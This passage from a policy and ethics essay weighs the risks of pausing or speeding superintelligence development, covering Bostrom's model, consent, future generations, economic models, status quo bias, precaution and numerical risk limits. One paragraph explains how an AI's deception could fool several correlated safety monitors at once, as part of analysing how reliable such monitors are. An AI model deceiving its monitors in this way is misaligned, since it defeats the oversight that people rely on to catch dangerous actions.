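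The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this defence in *Full speed ahead!*, calling it a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He argues that Bostrom can encourage people to rush and then say he was only exploring one perspective. Jan Kulveit, a forum critic, predicted that people would quote the paper in this way, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. The criticism is partly fair. Bostrom states the limits of his analysis clearly, but he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future generations don't count.

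### Doubts about the medical gains

The 1,400 years is an average, so it matters who would receive the treatments. Unequal access seriously weakens the argument only if it excludes nearly everyone. One forum critic suggested that only about 3,000 billionaires might receive them. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than a day, and launching would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were below about one in 80,000. If one person in a hundred lived another 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, people would live another 53.6 years on average, and the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe would be 25%. If half of people lived that long, it would be 94%.

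Another critic complained that Bostrom gives no probability that ordinary biotechnology will extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom does model this possibility. In one scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from about 16 months to more than six years if death rates fall to the same low level before the launch. But he treats it as a variation, and his main results don't show how likely it is. In the discussion he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow so far.

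In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares advise people who fear death to have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine can revive them, a choice that endangers nobody else. Bostrom thinks existing methods have at least some chance of working but points out that hardly anyone uses them. If they do work, a death during a pause may not be final, and waiting does less harm than his model assumes.

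The rule also gives every failed launch a value of zero years. Some failures might leave survivors, which would raise the acceptable risk, as Bostrom points out, but others might be worse than death. A forum critic worried that powerful people could use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such outcomes are at all likely, they lower the acceptable risk in a way that counting years of life does not capture.

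### Who agreed to the operation?

Building superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to the risk, unlike heart surgery, which a patient can refuse and which endangers nobody else. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build it, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly note that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying, who stand to gain most, whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure.

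Kulveit had also objected that the analysis replaces the patient's judgement with a social planner's. Bostrom replied that analysing the trade-offs can inform a decision without claiming the right to make it. That answers the charge of paternalism, but not the question of who should decide when people's interests conflict, as Bostrom acknowledges they do. Old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people have more reason to wait. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier date. But everyone has to share one launch date, so the date that suits an 85-year-old would impose a risk on her grandchild, and the date that suits the grandchild would impose a risk on her.

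Häggström also expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and some of the reluctance may be status quo bias. But if he is right, many of the people whose years of life Bostrom adds up would not want that trade, and calling it a benefit to them would require further argument.

### Do future generations count?

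Bostrom calls a view "person-affecting" if it considers only the interests of people who already exist, and "impersonal" if it also counts people who may or may not be born. Oliver Habryka objected that the person-affecting view leads to absurd results, since earlier generations who held it would have had reason to gamble humanity's survival on very small chances of immortality. He added that existing people also care about what happens after their deaths, so concern for them doesn't justify ignoring the future.

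Another participant defended Bostrom's approach by noting that people are having fewer children and that most political debate is about people now alive. Habryka pointed out that governments plan many decades ahead for nuclear waste and climate change, but Bostrom replied that they spend much less on these than on amenities for the current population. This evidence suggests that most people care somewhat about the future, but less than they care about themselves and their families.

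Even modest concern for later generations can greatly increase how long people would choose to wait. One reader reproduced Bostrom's basic model and asked how long people would delay the launch if they were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make it safer for those generations. With a 20% starting risk and research that cuts it by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of extinction would fall from about 19% to 6%.

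A forum critic illustrated the same omission with a lottery. In the go/no-go model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as a lottery that is certain to kill 97% of people, provided the survivors live for 1,400 years in both cases. Most people would think it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity to benefit the rest, but anyone who cares about later generations should consider the gamble with extinction even worse, because the lottery leaves survivors who can have children. Bostrom replied that the rule shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to develop. He also noted that the lottery would leave a few people with vastly longer lives than the rest. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they don't explain why extinction should count for no more than the deaths of the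 people then alive.

### Delay and extinction on the impersonal view

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) examines delay from an impersonal perspective. His baseline is a future in which people use very advanced technology to settle the accessible universe and support an enormous population. Every year of delay means that fewer of those people ever live, which is a huge loss. But extinction would mean that none of them do, so he concluded that a utilitarian should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible.

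If the future could last a billion years, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, about the figure in Bostrom's 2003 example. A five-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by five in a billion. For people now alive, the required reduction is much larger, at 2.7 percentage points in the first row of the table above.

Writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean what humanity would lose through extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term. Bostrom originally used it to mean what is lost through delay. Someone who quotes the term without saying which loss they mean could seem to be arguing for speed, when Bostrom's paper argues for safety.

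This comparison assumes that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in 10,000 from all natural disasters together. His estimates for everything except AI add up to roughly 9% a century, or a little under 0.1% a year. They are informed guesses, and they include permanent collapse as well as extinction. If superintelligence would have ended all these dangers at once, a five-year delay would add about half a percentage point of risk. On the impersonal view, that added risk is a far larger loss than the five years themselves.

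*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) assumes a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and a risk from launching AGI that falls by about 10% a year. The baseline is a later launch by a civilisation that might destroy itself while waiting. With these numbers, and assuming that a successful launch ends the background risk, the acceptable risk of launching is about 1%. If the launch risk starts at 20%, people would have to wait about 29 years for it to fall to that level.

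Bostrom's basic model gives 19% and eight months for the same rate of safety progress. The main difference is that Bostrom's model considers an individual's 2.5% chance of dying each year, while Binder's considers humanity's 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. Binder reaches the worrying conclusion that people who care mostly about their own survival should take greater risks than would be best for humanity, so a developer's leaders could rationally follow their own interests and launch too early.

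### What economists compare AI with

Economic models often measure the benefits of AI by how much richer people become. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction. In his simplest model, the economy grows by 10% a year while people use the AI, with a 1% risk of extinction each year. If they stop, consumption stays at the level it has reached and the danger ends, so his baseline is a world with no growth and no risk of extinction.

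In Jones's model, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction. Jones sets the initial value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, the value reaches ten times consumption after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer. By then they have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. Jones calls models with this kind of utility "remarkably unconcerned" with existential risk.

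The result changes sharply if the value of extra wealth falls faster as people get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At a coefficient of 2, people in the same model should stop after about four and a half years, having run a risk of only 4%. The technology and the baseline are the same in both cases, and only the value people place on becoming richer differs.

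Jones also considers an economic singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite within a finite time. According to Houlden's (2024) summary of *The AI Dilemma*, infinite consumption could justify any risk short of certain extinction if utility has no upper limit. At a coefficient of 2, utility has a limit, and with the numbers above it can rise only from 6 to 7, so even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most one in seven.

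Longer lives make AI more attractive even to cautious people, because extra years of life don't lose value as people get richer the way extra consumption does. According to Markus Academy's (2023) summary of a talk by Jones, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare treats ordinary deaths and extinction risk the same way, so a 10% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to 10% of people dying. Curing diseases can then directly offset the danger of extinction. The forum critic used the lottery to attack this equivalence, which is equally open to the objection about later generations.

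Besides using the AI or stopping, another option is to pay to make it safer, which Jones (2025) considers in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If spending could achieve a similar reduction in the risk from AI, it might provide some of the benefit of a pause without the delay.

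Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's *Existential Risk and Growth* uses a baseline in which dangerous technologies already exist, so a society that stops developing remains exposed to them indefinitely. Further growth can help by bringing new defences sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. As Bostrom summarises Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper, faster growth can shorten the "time of perils" when humanity is exposed to such technologies, and improve its long-term chances even if near-term risk rises. The model gives conditions under which this happens, but it does not give a single acceptable level of risk.

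Suppose, for illustration, that existing technologies carry a 0.1% risk of extinction every year. If nothing changes, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. If growth will end the danger in 100 years, the chance is about 90%. Doubling the speed of growth would end the danger in 50 years and raise the chance to 93%, even if it also raised the yearly risk to 0.15%. But if the yearly risk more than doubled, faster growth would make survival less likely.

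This argument works best for what Gan calls state hazard. Launching superintelligence would also carry a step hazard, which launching sooner doesn't reduce. If the step carries a 10% risk and five more years of research would lower it to 8%, waiting removes two percentage points of risk and adds half a point at Binder's background rate. The delay would increase the total risk only if the background rate were above about 0.4% a year.

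## Can any baseline be neutral, and when should an absolute limit replace it?

People who argue about delaying AI often treat the present course as a neutral baseline and assume that any departure from it needs a special reason. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, warn that this may be status quo bias, the mistake of judging an option better just because it is the existing one. In a study they describe, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

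Describing the same outcomes from a different baseline can also change people's choices. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600. Most (72%) preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. The first description starts from a baseline in which everyone dies, and the second from one in which nobody does. Similarly, "AI would save a million patients" and "a million patients would die because of a pause" may describe the same difference, but the second makes a pause sound worse.

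### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord test for status quo bias by asking people who think that changing a quantity would be bad whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present value can't be improved. Few values are so good that a small change either way makes things worse, and it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. Without a good explanation, we should suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord devised the test for people who oppose raising human intelligence but would hate to see it fall.

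We can apply the test to AI by treating the pace of development as the quantity. An opponent of slowing down passes if she would like AI to go faster. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay, quotes a paper arguing that concern for humanity's survival should usually lead people to speed technology up, since new technologies can reduce some dangers and richer societies will pay more for safety. An opponent of speeding up passes if he would welcome a slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report that calls for development towards superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. These opposite views both pass, so passing the test doesn't show that a view is correct. The test requires an explanation only from people who think that a slowdown and an acceleration would both be mistakes.

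It is less clear what "the present pace" means. Bostrom and Ord note that the status quo can be either the current value of a quantity or whatever results if nobody intervenes. These differ if AI progress is speeding up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, companies at full speed take about 15 months to get halfway and 3 more to finish. To keep the pace of the first year, somebody would have to slow development near the end.

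This ambiguity affects the dispute over the statement that AI company employees signed in July 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, most signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents want it to, and want to prevent only a far greater acceleration. Both camps could therefore claim to be defending the status quo.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test uses both meanings. Suppose a new algorithm is about to double the pace of AI progress, and a government limits computing power to keep the pace where it was. Years later the gains from the algorithm run out, and the limit now halves the pace. If you would have supported the limit and would now keep it, you have a strong reason to think halving the pace would be good today, even without the new algorithm. Supporters of faster AI can use the opposite case. A chip shortage halves the pace, and the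 government restores it with subsidies. When the shortage ends, the subsidies double the pace. Anyone who would keep them has a reason to want a doubling today.

### Reasons to prefer the present pace

One way to answer the test is to describe a process that keeps the present value close to the best one. Bostrom and Ord accept this answer for the ratio of heart size to body size, because evolution would have eliminated a much worse ratio. Someone might similarly argue that competition keeps AI development near the right pace. Gan's model shows how it could fail to do so. Each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates and hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving first. In the model, three racing companies finish in 18 months, but a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests would extend this to 69 months. Gan assumes many of the inputs, including how fast the companies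 race, so these figures are only illustrative.

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, lists other good reasons for keeping things as they are, such as the cost of switching and ignorance about the alternative. He treats failing the reversal test as evidence of irrationality, but not proof. He also argues that a bias towards the status quo can be rational when it protects existing things of value. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its drink with one that had done better in blind tastings, and customers objected because they didn't want to lose the original. People might likewise want to keep their work or their way of life even if AI offered something slightly better. But this is a reason to protect what exists now, which rapid AI development may threaten.

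In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord supposed. A complete pause is probably one of the harder cases. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less conclusive for large changes, because a large change spans a wider range of values, which is more likely to contain the best one. Someone can consistently think that AI should develop 20% more slowly and that stopping it would be a disaster. The pace of AI is also more than one quantity, since people could build a system quickly and launch it slowly, as Bostrom later suggested. The test is most useful against people who reject every small change in either direction.

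### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle is a more direct attempt to decide who should get the benefit of the doubt. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something that might be dangerous. Under these, an AI company would have to show that training a model was safe before starting.

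The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning the insecticide DDT protects wildlife but may expose people to malaria, and refusing nuclear power may mean burning more coal. A pause in AI development could similarly deprive patients of treatments or let a less careful developer take the lead. Anyone who finds the strong principle's advice clear has already chosen a baseline, because, according to Sunstein, it seems clear only when people notice some risks and overlook others, often the ones they already live with.

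Supporters of precaution reply that the options deserve unequal treatment if only one is irreversible. A country that pauses AI development can usually resume it, but nobody can reverse human extinction. To see when this matters, suppose a project has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 50.

- Starting now is worth 4 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50).
- Waiting a year costs 2. If the year reveals whether the project is harmful, people can drop a bad one, and waiting is worth 7 (0.9 × 10 − 2).
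- If people could instead start now and cancel a bad project for a loss of only 5, starting now would be worth 8.5.

Irreversibility makes waiting the better choice here, even though starting now has a positive expected value. But if the year of waiting reveals nothing, waiting is worth only 2 and starting now is better. The argument for a pause therefore depends on how much people would learn during it.

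Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that irreversible or global harms from AI would remove the chance to learn from accidents, which is how older industries gradually became safer. Sunstein himself later defended a version of the precautionary principle for irreversible harm, but warned that precautions can also cause irreversible harm. The deaths of patients during a pause are irreversible, and a temporary pause may become permanent.

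In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because he wants to change the default as well as gain time. Development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium would last until society found a compelling case for lifting it. He thinks ordinary standards of evidence should apply to anyone who imposes enormous risks on strangers. This gives a moral reason for putting the burden of proof on the developer, though it does not make the baseline neutral.

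### Limits in nuclear power, aviation and rail

Absolute limits let engineers compare a risk with a fixed number, but they may not remove the need to choose a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues give the British nuclear figures for the yearly risk that accidents at a plant will kill a particular person nearby. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which they judge by comparing the cost of each further precaution with the harm it would prevent. The system therefore relies on comparisons over much of its range.

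Regulators also used baselines to choose some of the best-known limits. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already faced. If that risk is five in 10,000 a year, the limit is one in two million a year.

Regulators derived the seemingly absolute aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour from a static baseline, the rate of past accidents. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or about one per ten million flight-hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed an aircraft had about 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure and divided the rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

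The European rail principle GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one, but it sets no numerical limit on risk. Engineers may accept more risk in one part of a railway if they remove at least as much from another. They can often compare the old and new systems well, because the two have similar parts and the old one has a long accident record.

GAMAB works badly for a danger that the existing system does not have. If the existing system is a world without advanced AI, the risk of losing control of such AI is zero, and the principle would forbid any model that raised it even slightly. If the existing system is the latest AI models, the principle would permit a very dangerous model as long as the others were equally dangerous. A regulator could avoid both problems by setting an absolute limit on the risk, regardless of how risky the existing system is.

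### Numerical limits for AI

Few developers have published a numerical limit on risk. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the highest probability they would accept for a given severity of harm. Outsiders could then debate the figure and notice if a company later relaxed it.

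Governments have mostly not set a maximum probability either. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophe partly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but doesn't cap its probability. According to Gan, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed.

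Two proposals that give numbers differ by a factor of about 11 million. In December 2025 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, commenting on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, asked companies to prove that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million. The AI Futures Project's monthly cap of 1% per company comes to about 11% a year. Russell compared his figure with the standards for nuclear reactors, so it reflects what people should tolerate, while the other cap reflects what the United States could achieve alone.

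Nobody could verify Russell's figure by waiting. To be 95% confident that a yearly risk is below one in 100 million, observers would need about 300 million years of operation without a failure. Aircraft engineers handle a similar problem by calculating the risk from parts they can test. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, and each fails once in 1,000 flights, all three will fail on the same flight about once in a billion flights.

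The calculation depends on the failures being independent, which is hard to show for AI safeguards. Suppose a company has three monitors that each miss one dangerous action in 1,000. If one in ten of the first monitor's misses is a deception that also fools the other two, the three together will miss about one dangerous action in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the rate for independent monitors.

The safety argument itself may also be wrong. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discussed fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Suppose a company calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, almost all of it from the possible flaw. One reason to expect such flaws, according to *Dark Speculation*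 (2025), is that analysts have not thought of many of the ways in which frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. The paper proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and another independently estimate their likelihood and damage. This should uncover some missing dangers, but nobody can tell how many would remain.

A limit as strict as Russell's would therefore work as a moratorium until researchers understood AI much better, which some supporters of the limit may want. A looser limit is easier to apply, but an assessor who can't tell a 0.5% monthly risk from a 3% one can't enforce a cap of 1%. The result would then depend on who has the burden of proof, as it does when an agency must decide whether a pause or a training run needs justifying.

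A limit also doesn't help in choosing among options that all exceed it. In Gan's model of racing companies, a race carries a 75% risk of catastrophe and a common rule carries a 4.1% risk, so both would exceed a 1% limit.

An absolute limit is a good replacement for a baseline when at least one option meets it and somebody can check that it does. An airline can always meet a safety limit by grounding the aircraft, and an AI company can always keep its next model from adding risk by not training it. A government could therefore reasonably set an absolute limit on the risk each company adds. It cannot eliminate the total risk from AI by decree, especially if other countries continue development. If no policy meets its limit on total risk, it should choose the policy with the lowest risk and keep the limit as a target.

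### When nobody can list the outcomes

Comparing policies with one another may also be impossible if people are unaware of most of what could happen. A gambler rolling a die knows all six possible results, but people deciding about AI have never thought of some of the possible outcomes. The outcomes they can name, such as "humans stay in control", cover a huge range of good and bad futures.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that this undermines decisions based on impartial altruism, the aim of bringing about the best consequences for everyone, however distant in space or time. His argument has three premises:

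1. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, people need a reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could weigh up every possible consequence, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason.
3. Their understanding of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

He concludes that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action to any other, which would include pausing and proceeding.

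Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause brings a benefit of 10 if it makes AI safer and a loss of 5 if it backfires. If the chance that it makes AI safer is p, its expected value compared with proceeding is 15p − 5, which is positive when p is above one-third. If the evidence supports any value of p between 0.2 and 0.6, the expected value could be anything from −2 to +4. Many people would take the middle of the range, 0.4, and support the pause, but DiGiovanni would regard that choice as arbitrary, since nothing in the evidence favours the middle. The options are not tied either. If they were, adding a benefit of 1 to the pause would make it the better option, but its expected value would still range from −1 to +5.

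Some critics reply that the consequences nobody has thought of are as likely to be good as bad, so they should cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consequence should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones, and that there is no reason to think the change will be exactly balanced. Others object that people face unknowns in everyday decisions too and still choose sensibly. He replies that people understand everyday problems much better and have a record of success with them, whereas altruists have repeatedly found new considerations that turned an apparently good plan into a bad one.

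*The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear how coarse someone's understanding has to be before their best guess becomes worthless. If one button were guaranteed to be catastrophic overall, people could surely justify avoiding it. Pausing AI is much less clear-cut, but people know something about chips, companies and treaties, and that may narrow the range of p enough to show whether pausing is better or worse overall.

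DiGiovanni also leaves room for other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion. His argument is about weighing up the whole future of the universe, so it does not automatically apply to a legislator who wants to protect her constituents over the next 20 years. She still has to estimate how rivals would respond to a pause, but researchers can gather evidence about that.

### Choosing the smallest regret

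Another response is to use a decision rule that needs no probabilities. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a reply to DiGiovanni, recommends choosing the option whose worst outcome is least terrible. For AI, it finds that this rule produces a tie, because dangerous systems might appear whether or not responsible developers pause. It then suggests asking how far practical measures could improve each worst case.

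Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, uses more of the available information. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result any option would have produced in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In this invented example, higher numbers are better.

| | AI would be dangerous | AI would be safe | Largest regret |
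|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 60 (regret 0) | 70 (regret 30) | 30 |
| Proceed | 0 (regret 60) | 100 (regret 0) | 60 |

The rule favours a pause, because its largest possible regret is the loss of 30 points of benefit from safe AI. Suppose someone adds a third possibility, in which AI would be safe but the institutions enforcing the pause would become a lasting dictatorship. If pausing then scores 10 and proceeding scores 90, the largest regret from pausing rises to 80, and the rule favours proceeding. A supporter of the pause could respond with a fourth possibility, in which proceeding leads to a future worse than extinction. If proceeding scores −50 there and pausing scores 50, the largest regret from proceeding is 100, and the rule favours pausing again. Because the rule doesn't use probabilities, these added possibilities change the result however unlikely they are.

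The worst-case rule would have favoured the pause throughout this example, because the pause's lowest score, 10, is always better than the lowest score from proceeding. But its result can also change if someone thinks of an outcome of the pause that is worse than the worst outcome of proceeding. Both rules can be applied without estimating probabilities, but someone still has to decide which outcomes to list, and that is hard when we are unaware of some of them.

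Minimax regret also depends on which options people list. Suppose somebody adds to the original table the option of racing ahead without any safeguards, which scores −100 if AI is dangerous and 140 if it is safe. The best score with safe AI is now 140, so the regret from pausing if AI is safe rises to 70, while the largest regret from proceeding stays at 60. Racing ahead has a largest regret of 160, so nobody who follows the rule would choose it, but adding it changes the recommendation from pausing to proceeding.
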